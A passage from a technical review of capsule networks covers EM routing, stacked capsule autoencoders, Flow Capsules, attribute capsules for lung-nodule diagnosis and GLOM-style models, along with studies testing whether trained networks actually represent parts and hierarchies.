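The reported 45% reduction in errors was from the previous best result of 2.56% to 1.4%. Hinton and colleagues reached 1.4% by averaging the network's outputs over several crops of each test image. With one crop, the reduction was 30%. The earlier CNN had also used additional versions of the input images and distorted training examples. The capsule network had 310,000 parameters, while the earlier CNN had an estimated 2.7 million.

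Routing mattered far more here than it had for CapsNet on MNIST. The network also classified images from new viewpoints more accurately than a CNN. Hinton and colleagues trained it on a third of the viewpoints and stopped when its error on familiar viewpoints matched their CNN's, at 3.7%. On unfamiliar viewpoints, its error was 13.5%, compared with 20% for the CNN.

These accuracy results are consistent with pose matrices that track the viewpoint, but they don't show it directly. The most direct evidence from inside the network was a set of plots showing how far the votes lay from each class capsule's mean for three test images. The votes for a truck and a human figure gathered around the right class, but a plane was confused with a car in the third routing cycle. The plots show that the clustering works, but not what the clustered capsules represent. Hinton and colleagues wrote only that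 a pose matrix "could learn to represent" the relation between an entity and the viewer, and they reported no test of whether any entry in the matrix tracked a toy's known angle or elevation.

EM routing removes one obstacle to readable dimensions. It measures the spread along each of a capsule's 16 numbers separately, so rotating the capsule's space changes the result, unlike in CapsNet's routing. Training can therefore favor some axes over others, though not necessarily axes such as tilt or size.

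### Learning parts without labels

Training the network to generate images from its pose numbers is a more direct way to give those numbers a meaning. The transforming auto-encoder did this using pairs of images with a known shift between them. The method in *Stacked Capsule Autoencoders* (Kosiorek, Sabour and colleagues, 2019) needed only single unlabelled images.

The stacked capsule autoencoder has a fixed number of part capsules, 24 for MNIST. Each has its own template, a small learned picture that is 11 by 11 pixels for MNIST. For each image, an encoder calculates the probability that each part is present, along with six pose numbers that cover rotation, translation, scale and shear. The decoder moves, turns and stretches each template accordingly, then combines the results into a copy of the image, which the network is trained to make accurate.

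The decoder uses the pose numbers only to transform a template geometrically, so a translation number describes where the template goes. The templates are pictures that a person can look at, and on MNIST they resemble pen strokes. But any set of templates that reproduces the images well gives a low loss, whether or not a person would call them parts.

The upper level reverses CapsNet's direction of voting. An encoder takes in all the parts together and proposes a few objects, and each object then predicts the pose of every part. The prediction for part $m$ from object $k$ is

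$$V_{k,m} = \text{OV}_k\,\text{OP}_{k,m}$$

where $\text{OV}_k$ is the object's pose relative to the viewer and $\text{OP}_{k,m}$ is the part's pose relative to the object. Training makes the actual part poses probable under these predictions. The model treats each part as having a single parent, the object that best explains it, so a parse tree does not have to be pieced together from partial couplings. It also needs no routing cycles.

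Without extra constraints, such a network tends to use either all of its capsules or the same few for every image. Kosiorek and colleagues added losses that encourage it to use different capsules for different images. When they removed the main loss, average accuracy on MNIST fell from 95.3% to 72.4%, and results varied widely between training runs.

Their most direct test of grouping used points instead of images. Each example contained up to 11 points from two squares and a triangle with random positions, sizes and angles, and the model had to group the points by shape. Its best version assigned 2.8% of the points wrongly, compared with 26% for a version without the geometric decoder. This is good evidence that the upper level can assemble wholes when it is given the parts.

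Kosiorek and colleagues measured how well the active object capsules predicted an image's category. They sorted the images into ten clusters by their object capsules, then matched the clusters to the categories. Accuracy was 98.7% on MNIST, 55.3% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 25.0% on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs), where the best competing method reached 57.6%. They suggested that fixed templates cannot describe real photographs well enough. They showed the learned templates as examples but did not score them against labelled parts.

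Sabour, Tagliasacchi and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Part Representation by Flow Capsules*, found that the templates could fail even on simple pictures. They trained the stacked network on Geo, a set of computer-generated images of coloured circles, squares and triangles. The network roughly redrew the images, but its templates did not show coherent parts. When they added textures and photographic backgrounds, the templates turned into blobs, because a network that has to redraw the whole image must also use its templates for the background.

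Flow Capsules use motion to separate a part from its surroundings, without having to redraw texture. The pixels of a forearm, for example, tend to move together whatever the colour of the sleeve. Each capsule holds a code for the part's shape, four numbers for its pose (position, rotation and size), and a depth that determines which parts cover others. A decoder turns the shape code into a mask that marks the area the part occupies.

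Training uses pairs of neighbouring video frames. If $P$ and $P'$ are a part's poses in the two frames, the network calculates the movement of the part as

$$T = P' \circ P^{-1}$$

which maps a pixel from the first frame to the part's own coordinates and from there to the second frame. The network moves the visible pixels of every part in this way and compares the result with the real second frame. An incorrect mask or pose moves the wrong pixels and increases the error. After training, the network needs only one still image.

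Sabour and colleagues did test whether the learned parts matched human ones. They compared the masks with correct outlines, using the same intersection-over-union score as network dissection. The table includes two earlier methods that learn from motion, PSD and R-NEM.

| Images and parts | Flow Capsules | PSD | R-NEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geo, all shapes | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Exercise videos, torso | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
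| Exercise videos, left leg | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Exercise videos, right leg | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Exercise videos, all parts | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

PSD was trained with the true motion, which gave it an advantage. A score of 0.58 means that two regions of equal size share about 73% of their area, far more than the 8% needed to pass in network dissection. On the exercise videos, each capsule also matched the same body part, such as the head or the right leg, across different images. The test set contained only 30 labelled images from these videos, so the scores for people are less reliable than those for the shapes.

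Adding textures and photographic backgrounds lowered the shape score only slightly, to 0.89. Without depth, the score on plain shapes fell from 0.96 to 0.54. With depth, the network could represent a partly hidden circle as a whole circle behind another object, so it did not need a separate part for each visible fragment.

Training on motion also limits which parts the network can find. A cat's eyes and nose move with its head, so this training does not teach the network to separate them, although a person would name each one. The mask scores also do not measure whether a classifier depends on the parts. In a separate experiment, Sabour and colleagues put Flow Capsules underneath the object capsules of the stacked network. With images sorted into four clusters, accuracy on Geo rose from 0.48 to 0.79. On the textured version it rose only from 0.49 to 0.52, even though the masks there were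 nearly as good.

### Assigning meanings with labels

Medical experts often already have names for the features they want a network to use. Radiologists describe a lung nodule by attributes such as how round it is, how sharp its margin is and whether spikes extend from its edge. *Encoding Visual Attributes in Capsules for Explainable Medical Diagnoses* (LaLonde, Torigian and Bagci, 2019) introduced X-Caps, a network with one 16-number capsule for each of six attributes. Training pushes each capsule's output toward the average score that at least three radiologists gave the nodule for that attribute. A final layer predicts malignancy from the attribute capsules alone.

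CapsNet's routing makes the higher capsules compete for each part, which does not suit this arrangement. A nodule can be round and have a sharp margin, so the same visual evidence may need to reach both capsules in full. LaLonde and colleagues therefore calculated each coefficient separately:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\exp(b_{ij})+1}$$

Every logit starts at 1, so every attribute starts with a coefficient of 0.73. With the original softmax restored, accuracy on malignancy fell from 86.4% to 80.7%.

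They also changed the other losses. A decoder reconstructs only the pixels that belong to the nodule, so training puts less pressure on the capsules to encode the background. For malignancy, the target is a bell curve fitted to the radiologists' scores instead of a single number. The curve is narrower when the radiologists agree, so the loss penalises uncertain predictions in those cases and confident ones when they disagree.

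LaLonde and colleagues tested X-Caps on 646 benign and 503 malignant nodules from CT scans, after excluding nodules with an average malignancy score of 3. They compared it with HSCNN, a three-dimensional CNN that also predicts attributes before malignancy.

| Predicted property | X-Caps accuracy | HSCNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subtlety | 90.4% | 71.9% |
| Sphericity | 85.4% | 55.2% |
| Margin | 84.1% | 72.5% |
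| Lobulation | 70.7% | not available |
| Spiculation | 75.2% | not available |
| Texture | 93.1% | 83.4% |
| Malignancy | 86.4% | 84.2% |

An adapted CapsNet reached 77.0% on malignancy, and the best network without attributes reached 87.1%. In this case, readable features reduced accuracy only slightly. The attribute scores also directly test whether the capsules match human concepts, but the test was lenient. The scale runs from 1 to 5, and a prediction counted as correct if it came within one point of the radiologists' score, so a network that always predicted 3 would be correct for every nodule scored between 2 and 4. The HSCNN figures come from its original publication, so the comparison was not controlled.

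It is harder to know whether the diagnosis depends only on the named attributes. LaLonde and colleagues argue that the final layer's weights show exactly how much each attribute contributed to a diagnosis. But that layer receives each capsule's full vector of 16 numbers, while the attribute score is only the vector's length. The rest of the information in the vector can also help predict malignancy, in ways the attribute's name does not describe. For example, the length of a "sphericity" capsule's vector could correctly represent sphericity while its direction encodes something about the nodule's size. LaLonde and colleagues checked the attributes visually by varying single dimensions and redrawing the nodules, but the accuracy scores do not measure whether the diagnosis uses this extra information. They also reported that training was fragile and that many random starting points failed to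 give good results.

Proto-Caps, another network for diagnosing nodules, limits the information its capsules can pass to the classifier. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) describes how it stores typical examples, called prototypes, for each attribute capsule. To make a diagnosis, the network replaces each capsule's output with the vector of its closest prototype and classifies the combined vectors. Information in the original capsule can therefore affect the diagnosis only by changing which prototype is closest. The doctor can see the chosen example for each attribute next to the scores. The reported accuracy was 93% for the diagnosis and 92% on average for the attributes.

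*ParseCaps* (2024) also gives a medical network a layer of concept capsules, and replaces the usual routing with two forms of attention, which weights inputs by how relevant they are to one another. iCaps combines supervised disentanglement with a penalty on redundant concepts. The penalty encourages capsules to hold separate information. Attribute labels alone do not guarantee this, since two capsules can each predict their own attribute well and still contain much of the same information.

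### Replacing routing with islands of agreement

Labels can define what a capsule represents, but a capsule network still needs a fixed set of capsules chosen in advance and must connect parts to wholes for each image. Hinton's 2021 proposal, GLOM, removes both steps. It divides the image into patches and gives each patch a column of vectors, one for each level of the part-whole hierarchy. A patch on a cat's ear might have one vector for the ear, one for the head and one for the cat. A patch on the eye would have a different vector at the lowest level but the same vectors for the head and the cat.

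Patches that share nearly the same vector at some level form an island of agreement. The parse tree is the nesting of these islands, for example an ear island and an eye island inside a larger head island. One can read the tree by comparing the vectors of neighbouring patches, without coupling coefficients.

GLOM was a proposal, without a working system. In 2022, Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, in *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks*, built a version called Agglomerator. It updates the vector $l^k$ at level $k$ of a column by averaging four contributions:

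$$l^k_t = \text{avg}\big(\omega_l\, l^k_{t-1},\; \omega_{BU} N_{BU}(l^{k-1}_{t-1}),\; \omega_{TD} N_{TD}(l^{k+1}_{t-1}),\; \omega_A A(L^k_{t-1})\big)$$

Each vector is updated from four contributions: its previous value, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, and a weighted mixture of the vectors at the same level in other columns. The weighted mixture pulls the columns toward agreement. The network first learns to give images of the same category similar representations, and a classifier is then added.

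Agglomerator had an error rate of 11.2% on CIFAR-10, close to CapsNet's 10.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, its error rate was 41.0%, compared with 82.0% for CapsNet and 27.8% for a standard CNN pretrained on a larger dataset. Agglomerator used 72 million parameters, roughly ten times as many as CapsNet.

To illustrate interpretability, Garau and colleagues showed the islands for a few handwritten digits and photographs. The vectors pointed in many directions at the lowest level, formed several groups at the middle levels and merged into an object and a background at the top. The researchers did not score the islands against labelled parts, so it is unclear how often a middle-level island would match a head or a wheel. Islands can also form simply because neighbouring patches look alike or because the update rule averages their vectors.

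The animal and vehicle categories overlapped by 2% in a two-dimensional summary of Agglomerator's final representations, compared with 12% to 24% for four other networks, including 20% for matrix capsules. This overlap measures how a network relates categories such as horses and trucks, and doesn't show whether it divides a horse into parts.

Another of their experiments shows why accuracy can't be used to test whether islands have formed. Garau and colleagues considered the mixing between columns essential for islands to emerge, but removing it only changed the error on CIFAR-10 from 12.8% to 12.7%. If they are right that islands need this mixing, the network classifies equally well without the structure that was supposed to explain its decisions.

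In *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, Modi and Rawat (2026) support dropping routing because they think it expects too much of gradient-based training. The capsules for a lip and an ear, for example, must both send votes to the one capsule that represents the face, so a network with $N$ parts and $M$ wholes has to determine $N \times M$ couplings. They also object to the 4 × 4 pose matrix, because training does not ensure that the right entries hold rotation and translation. Finding out what the learned matrices contain would require aligning them with known poses.

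In their alternative, the lip and the ear each predict a separate vector for the face. If the two vectors are close, the parts belong to the same face, and a clustering algorithm can recover the groups. This postpones deciding how many wholes an image contains but doesn't avoid it, since the algorithm they name, k-means, needs the number of clusters as an input.

The objection to the pose matrix holds for the 2018 design, where the losses leave most entries without a fixed meaning. It does not apply to the stacked capsule autoencoder, whose decoder determines what each pose number does. The objection to routing has less support. Modi and Rawat say that training at scale could not solve the problem, but they report no experiment to show this, and on smallNORB additional routing cycles cut the error by four fifths.

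Modi and Rawat also try to prevent a failure specific to GLOM, in which all levels end up with the same vector and the hierarchy disappears. This can happen if the vector for a whole is just the average of the vectors for its parts. They want each part vector to keep a fixed angle to the vector of its whole, which they call a canonical lock. In small trials with three part vectors and one whole vector, the parts settled at right angles to the whole after about 30 or 60 steps, depending on the starting arrangement. They acknowledge that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway, but reply that a network could be trained to reach any chosen angle. That would show that locks are possible, but not that they encode parts.

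The face experiment used a hierarchy of five levels, with a classifier trained at each. The lowest level has 11 classes, including the left eyebrow, the nose and the upper lip, and higher levels merge these into larger regions. In the decoded example, one pixel belongs to the left eyebrow, then to the eyebrows, the upper face and finally the face. Because the labels supply this hierarchy, the example shows that the network can learn to classify regions at several scales, but not that parts and wholes emerge from agreement between vectors.

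The accuracies for that face were 91.9% at the lowest level and 90.0% at the next. Merging classes cannot make a correct answer wrong, so accuracy could not have fallen if the two levels had agreed everywhere. If these figures are shares of pixels, the network assigned at least 1.9% of the pixels to a part that did not belong to the whole it predicted for them. Modi and Rawat reported accuracies only for this face and left quantitative results to a later paper.

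## Do trained capsule networks contain the parts and hierarchies they were designed for?

Tests of trained networks that use CapsNet, the 2017 design with routing by agreement, have mostly not found the intended parts and hierarchies. Researchers found routes that hardly change from image to image, capsules that are always on or never on, and little sign that the lower capsules represent parts. There is less evidence on EM routing, but much of it is also negative.

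High accuracy does not show that a capsule network contains the parts and hierarchies it was designed for, because a network can recognise a 4 without representing its strokes separately. Punjabi, Schmid and Katsaggelos (2019), in *Examining the Benefits of Capsule Neural Networks*, wrote that the 2017 results were impressive but did not necessarily prove that capsules had the properties claimed for them.

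### Routes that barely change

A parse tree should differ between images. A capsule that represents a vertical stroke, for example, should send its output to one parent when the stroke belongs to a 1 and to another when it belongs to a 4. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for such changes in 121 architectures with one to eight routing layers, 81 trained on handwritten digits and 40 on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Unlike the original CapsNet, the deeper networks had layers that could represent intermediate parts.

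They also put five convolutional layers before the capsules, and each primary capsule receives input from the whole image. The digit networks have only 16 to 64 capsules per layer, compared with 1,152 primary capsules in the original. Several layers of the original squashing function would shrink weak signals to almost nothing, so they used a new one that turns an input of length 0.1 into an output of length 0.095 instead of 0.01. The digit networks run ten routing cycles instead of three, which should sharpen the couplings if the votes agree.

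To measure how much a capsule's routing varies, they recorded its coupling coefficient for each of its $n$ possible parents over many images and calculated the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each parent. They compared these values with those of a "perfect" router, which sends everything to a single parent for each image and chooses all $n$ parents equally often:

$$\text{dyr} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)}}$$

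This dynamic routing rate is 1 for the perfect router and 0 for a capsule whose couplings never change, whether it sends all its output to one parent or splits it equally among ten. Multiplying the rate by $n$ gives what Mitterreiter and colleagues call the expected number of target capsules.

Their main results come from ten training runs of a network with four routing layers. Each layer has 16 capsules except the last, which has one for each digit. They stopped training when accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits reached 99.2%.

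| Capsule layer | Live capsules | Routing rate | Effective number of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (primary capsules) | 16.0 of 16 | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 of 16 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 of 16 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 of 16 | 0.38 | 3.78 |
| 5 (digit capsules) | 10 of 10 | none | none |

The number of targets measures how much a capsule's routing varies and is not a literal count, so a capsule that switched cleanly and evenly between two of seven parents would score 2.9 rather than 2. Capsules in the second layer have about seven live parents and score 1.72, so their routing varies less than in that example, and each capsule's route is nearly fixed once it is active. The fourth layer scores higher, which Mitterreiter and colleagues attribute to the classification loss acting on the digit capsules directly above it.

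On CIFAR-10 the routes varied even less. The best network with one routing layer had 128 primary capsules, each with ten possible parents, but its effective number of targets was 0.62.

A fixed route can be correct. A nose capsule, for example, should always have the same parent, because a nose always belongs to a face. The tree could still differ between images if each capsule were active only when its part was present. The case against the parse tree therefore depends on the capsules' activations as well as their routing.

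### Capsules that are always on or never on

All 16 primary capsules in the same networks were active for every image, with an average length of 0.95 out of a possible 1. A capsule's length is meant to show whether a part is present, but a capsule that is always active can't show that a stroke is present in one image and missing from another. Its direction could still carry information about the digit.

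Many capsules in the higher layers never switched on. Mitterreiter and colleagues call a capsule dead if the average and standard deviation of its length across the images are both below small thresholds. On average, 1.1 of the 16 capsules in the second layer were dead, 9.0 in the third and 10.1 in the fourth. The problem was worse in some other networks. In the best digit network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead.

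The remaining three capsules were too few to give each of the ten digits its own node. But the network still classified 84% of the affNIST digits correctly, so the capsules' directions must have carried enough information for the next layers to distinguish many of the digits. It was therefore hard to tell from the accuracy that most of the layer was unused.

Part of the explanation lies in how gradients pass through a capsule. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the amount by which a small change in the weight would change the loss. For a lower capsule with output $u_i$ and votes $\hat{u}_{j|i} = W_{ij}u_i$, the gradients are

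$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{u}_{j|i}}\,u_i^{\top} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \sum_j W_{ij}^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{u}_{j|i}}$$

The gradient for a capsule's outgoing weights is proportional to the capsule's output, and the gradient for the output is proportional to those weights. If both the weights and the output are close to zero, their gradients are too, so training barely changes them. The capsule's incoming weights also barely change, because their gradient is calculated from the gradient for the output.

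The digit capsules avoid this problem because the margin loss acts directly on their lengths. For the correct digit, the gradient with respect to the capsule's output has size $2(0.9 - \|v\|)$, so it is largest when the output is shortest. The intermediate capsules have no loss of their own. Plots of the training runs showed that once an intermediate capsule's output had fallen to zero, it stayed there, as the equations predict.

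The equations explain why dead capsules stay dead but not why so many die. The competition built into routing probably contributes. A lower capsule's coupling coefficients sum to 1 across its possible parents, so a particular parent may receive little if every lower capsule sends most of its output elsewhere. In transformer attention, the weights instead sum to 1 across the inputs to each output, so every output receives something. Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that attention avoids the vanishing gradient for this reason. They also cite Rawlinson, Ahmed and Kowadlo (2018), who found that capsules do not specialise without supervision.

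They then tested whether the lengths depend on viewpoint. Rotating a digit should change the direction of a capsule's output but not its length, since the part is still there. They collected one capsule's lengths for a set of images in a vector $v^{(1)}$ and its lengths for transformed copies in $v^{(2)}$, and calculated

$$\frac{v^{(1)}\cdot v^{(2)}}{\|v^{(1)}\|\,\|v^{(2)}\|}$$

The result is 1 if the lengths do not change. In every layer below the digit capsules, it fell as the rotation, shearing, scaling or shift became stronger. Because lengths are never negative, even unrelated lengths can give a result well above zero, so the measure tends to make a network look more stable than it is.

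The original CapsNet also failed this test, but its failure is less damaging because each of its primary capsules receives input from only part of the image. When a stroke moves from one capsule's window into another's, the first capsule should switch off and the second should switch on. The primary capsules in the larger study receive input from the entire image, so this cannot explain their failure.

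### What the dimensions and part capsules respond to

Tawalbeh and Oramas examined the capsules' contents more directly. They trained CapsNet and a network with EM routing on MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (portraits of celebrities). On the digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN, they repeated the 2017 experiment of changing one number in a class capsule and having the decoder redraw the image.

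Sabour and colleagues had varied each number between −0.25 and 0.25. Tawalbeh and Oramas first measured the values that occur in trained networks, and found that CapsNet's ranged from −0.55 to 0.5 on MNIST and from −0.6 to 0.6 on SVHN. The narrower range can therefore miss part of what a dimension does. In two newer capsule networks, changes within the narrower range barely altered the redrawn digits, while the wider range produced clear rotations and deformations.

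Over the wider range, many single dimensions changed several visual features at once. For the MNIST digits 1 to 4, one dimension altered both rotation and stroke thickness. Some digits use only a small part of the full range, so a value from its edge may be unnatural for them. Tawalbeh and Oramas repeated the experiment with a separate range for each digit and still saw features change together. The network with EM routing behaved similarly. Tawalbeh and Oramas concluded that the representations might be interpretable but are not disentangled.

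They judged these changes mostly by eye, without a score for how many features each dimension controls. They also observed that the same dimension can represent different features for different classes. This observation is weaker evidence, because CapsNet learns separate matrices for each digit capsule, so nothing in the design makes the fifth dimension of the capsule for the digit 2 correspond to the fifth dimension of the capsule for the digit 7.

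Their other test concerned the relation between parts and wholes. If a primary capsule represents part of a digit, the pixels that affect it should lie within the region that affects the digit capsule. They tested this in four steps:

1. Select the 200 primary capsules with the strongest couplings to the predicted class.
2. Let only one of these capsules pass its output upward, and calculate how strongly each pixel affects the resulting prediction. This gives a heat map for the part.
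3. Make a heat map for the class capsule and keep only the pixels above a threshold, which gives the region of the whole.
4. Calculate how much of the part's heat falls inside that region.

A score of 100% means all of the part's heat lies inside the whole. The average scores for individual primary capsules were as follows.

| Dataset | CapsNet, threshold 0.1 | CapsNet, 0.25 | CapsNet, 0.5 | EM routing, threshold 0.1 | EM routing, 0.25 | EM routing, 0.5 |
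|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31% | 12% | 3% | 22% | 8% | 2% |
| SVHN | 60% | 26% | 6% | 52% | 19% | 4% |
| CelebA | 44% | 18% | 4% | 52% | 19% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73% | 33% | 5% | 50% | 13% | 1% |

It is hard to tell whether the scores are as low as they look, because they depend on the size of the whole's region. A higher threshold shrinks that region, so less of the heat can fall inside it. Heat spread evenly over the image, as expected by chance, would score the share of the image that the region covers, so 3% could be better than chance for a very small region.

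Tawalbeh and Oramas also point out a problem with their own test. Their heat maps consist of scattered points, but overlap measures of this kind favour smooth, continuous maps. A capsule could respond to a stroke within the digit and still score badly because the two sets of points rarely coincide. Merging the maps of all 200 capsules did not solve the problem. The CapsNet scores fell to 62%, 24% and 4% on CIFAR-10 and did not change on MNIST. The test did not show a part-whole relation between the capsules, but it could have missed one.

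One of their results is somewhat more consistent with capsules representing parts. They compared the ten primary capsules that were most important for each digit. In CapsNet, 1 and 7 shared four of these capsules, while 0 and 9 shared one. Digits might share capsules because they have similar strokes. However, the shared capsules were much less active than those that served a single digit, so the network apparently relied more on class-specific capsules than on common parts.

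Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas, in *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, studied only EM routing. They added a decoder to the 2018 design, trained it on MNIST, and then changed single entries of the class capsules' pose matrices. Changing some entries affected a specific detail of the decoded digit, such as the curve at the top of a 7, the length of the lower curve of a 5, or how open the top of a 4 is. Changing others altered the entire digit in several ways at once.

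These details are easy to name, but they describe the digit's shape rather than its position relative to a viewer. Bondarenko and colleagues consider "pose" a misleading word for them.

Bondarenko and colleagues also compared the average activation of each capsule type across the ten digits. The class capsules' averages differed clearly between digits, as they are trained to do. In the layer below, the activations lay in a narrow range and the averages looked similar for every digit. The plotted activations of the primary capsules were all close to 0.5, halfway between present and absent.

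One weakness of this result is that it averages over copies of each capsule type that cover different places in the image, so a stroke detected at a few positions would change the averages only slightly. Even so, a reader could not learn from these activations which parts the network had found in a 7.

### Images with known parts

Photographs and handwritten digits do not have their parts labelled, so it is hard to tell whether a capsule has found one. *SynDaCaTE* (Levi and van der Wilk, 2025) avoids this problem by using a program to draw the images. Each character is one of ten types and consists of up to four lines. The program records the endpoints, thickness and brightness of every line, and the position, size, rotation and other properties of each character.

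They define inferring a part-whole hierarchy as recovering the type and pose of every object in the image, including both wholes and parts. This requires finding the parts in the pixels and working out the wholes from those parts. Routing by agreement addresses only how to infer the wholes, and CapsNet uses two ordinary convolutions to find the parts.

Levi and van der Wilk first trained CapsNet and a small modern CNN to name the character in an image. They trained both networks for 5,000 steps on sets of 100 to 60,000 images. The CNN was significantly more accurate when there were few training images, but this result alone didn't show which ability CapsNet lacked.

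To separate the two, they trained another CNN to predict the poses of the lines. Images redrawn from its predictions were reasonably accurate but not perfect. They then trained a new CapsNet and a new CNN on the activations of this network's last hidden layer, which contain information about the lines, instead of on the images.

Given the parts, both networks learned from much less data and performed about equally well. Supplying the parts helped CapsNet more than the CNN, so Levi and van der Wilk concluded that CapsNet's bottleneck was finding parts in the pixels. But even with the parts supplied, CapsNet was no more efficient than the CNN at recognising the whole, which is the task its routing was designed for.

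The comparison on raw images slightly favored the CNN, which had several modern components, while CapsNet was a public implementation with its default settings. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap. The evidence is also indirect, because Levi and van der Wilk inferred the bottleneck from accuracy and did not search the primary capsules for lines. But their conclusion fits the larger study, in which the primary capsules were always active and varied with the viewpoint. Mitterreiter and colleagues also blamed the layers that produce the primary capsules.

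Levi and van der Wilk also tested how well other networks can assemble wholes from parts. They gave each network the exact lines of one to three characters in random order, and the network had to predict the type and pose of the character each line belonged to. A SetTransformer, which uses attention and has no routing, had less than a tenth of the other networks' error when it had at least two attention layers. Doubling the width of a one-layer version hardly helped. The comparison did not include CapsNet, but it shows that a network can learn to group parts into wholes without routing by agreement.

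### What routing contributes

If a network works just as well when all its coupling coefficients are equal, those coefficients are a weak explanation of its decisions. Several groups have tested this by training otherwise similar networks with and without routing.

| Networks and test | Accuracy with routing | Accuracy with equal couplings |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet, affNIST | 79% | 81.8% |
| CapsNet with shared vote matrices, affNIST | 89.0% | 93.2% |
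| CapsNet, overlapping digits | 93.3% | 90.1% |
| 21 networks with one to four routing layers, affNIST | 84–88% | 88–92% |
| 21 networks with one to four routing layers, CIFAR-10 | 66–79% | 13–79% |

The first three rows come from Gu and colleagues, who took some of the affNIST figures from earlier work by Gu and Tresp. The last two rows come from Mitterreiter and colleagues and show the networks with the highest accuracy under routing, which should favour routing slightly. Even so, equal couplings were more accurate on affNIST for all 21 networks, by three to eight percentage points.

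Mitterreiter and colleagues write that uniform routing, which keeps all couplings equal, gives higher accuracy on both datasets, but in their figures it never does on CIFAR-10. It ties with routing twice and loses the other 19 comparisons. In three cases it reached only 13% to 21% accuracy, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. Mitterreiter and colleagues also report that Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019) found that routing did not improve the accuracy of several capsule variants. Together, these results do not show that routing is always useless.

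The benefits of capsule networks need not come from assembling parts. On overlapping digits, Gu and colleagues found that other components mattered more than routing. Making all primary capsules share one set of vote matrices lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 86.4%, and removing the squashing function instead lowered it to 87.2%. Separate matrices, like variable couplings, let the network learn a wider range of functions, whether or not the capsules represent parts.

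Compactness was lower with routing for all six transformations that Gu and colleagues tested, not just rotation and horizontal shifts. The version without routing scored between five and 24 times as high.

Removing routing before training only indirectly tests whether the coupling coefficients explain a network's behavior. It shows that a network can learn to work without routing, but a network trained with routing may still depend on its coupling coefficients. Testing this requires intervening in the trained network.

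Bondarenko and colleagues calculated each capsule's average coupling to every capsule above it in their EM network. They ranked a capsule as more important the more these averages differed, because a capsule that sends equal shares to every parent has little effect on which parent becomes active. They then silenced the lowest-ranked 14%, 42% and 58% of the inputs to the three routing layers, and accuracy fell from 97% to 91%. Silencing capsules in only one layer lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

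The coefficients therefore contain some information about which capsules matter, but how much is less clear without a comparison that silences the same number of capsules at random. The ranking also uses averages over the whole training set, so it identifies capsules that are important in general, while a parse tree would have to show which capsules were important for one particular image. The ranking could be useful even if the routes rarely change between images.

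Tawalbeh and Oramas also kept only 35 selected filters in the first convolution and ten selected units in the primary capsule layer. CapsNet's accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.1% to 95.1% when they chose the capsules without reference to the predicted class, and to 78.5% when they used the couplings to that class. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure raised accuracy from 84.3% to more than 99%. Such a large gain from switching off most of a network is implausible, so these figures are poor evidence for or against the couplings.

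A more basic problem with reading the tree from couplings alone is that a part's contribution to a whole is the coupling coefficient multiplied by the vote. A coupling of 0.9 with a vote of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a coupling of 0.1 with a vote of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2, so the branch with the weaker coupling has more than twice the effect. A network with equal couplings can therefore still give some parts more influence than others.

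### The robustness argument

Gu and colleagues compared CapsNet with a CNN that used global average pooling, varying the width of the filters from 3 to 11 pixels. The CNN was more accurate on affNIST at all five widths tested. At a width of 3, it reached 86.6% and CapsNet 61.4%. CapsNet's early advantage on new viewpoints, which had seemed to be indirect evidence that it represented parts and wholes, did not hold against this CNN.

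Gu and colleagues attribute CapsNet's advantage over the weaker 2017 CNN to its larger filters, but their results only partly support this. With filters 3 pixels wide, the CNN was slightly ahead, at 64.6%. Widening the filters to 7 pixels raised CapsNet to 75.8% but the CNN only to 66.8%, so something else in CapsNet must also have helped. It was probably not the routing, since CapsNet did better on the same test with equal couplings.

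Capsule networks also had some reputation for resisting adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer, but the evidence is mixed. Gu and colleagues cite one group that reported high resistance with a new form of routing and another that found CapsNet as easy to fool as a CNN. The decoder can help detect altered images, because the redrawn digit may not match the input, but a later attack designed for capsule networks evaded this check more often. Gu and colleagues found it too difficult to draw a firm conclusion.

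### Larger images and deeper networks

A useful hierarchy for photographs would need several levels, but capsule networks have not worked well with many layers. In experiments by Mitterreiter and colleagues, the best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 78% with one routing layer and 79% with two, then fell to 77%, 69%, 49% and 43% with three, four, five and six. Paik, Kwak and Kim had also found that adding layers did not improve the accuracy of several capsule designs. Dead capsules are one possible explanation, since training can lose more information with each added layer.

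The number of weights is another obstacle. Because each pair of capsules has its own matrix, this number grows with both the size of the image and the number of classes. CapsNet's routing layer needs 1.5 million weights for MNIST but would need about 44 billion for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, at the usual image width of 224 pixels. Later designs reduce the number by sharing matrices across positions or using smaller ones.

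As of the 2023 study, the best capsule network on ImageNet was one that Ahmed and Torresani published in 2019. Its first guess was correct for 60.07% of the images, which Mitterreiter and colleagues compared with 90.88% for a transformer and 90.02% for a CNN. The original CapsNet had no demonstrated result on ImageNet. In 2025, Levi and van der Wilk wrote that the field had largely forgotten capsule networks in favour of CNNs and attention-based networks.

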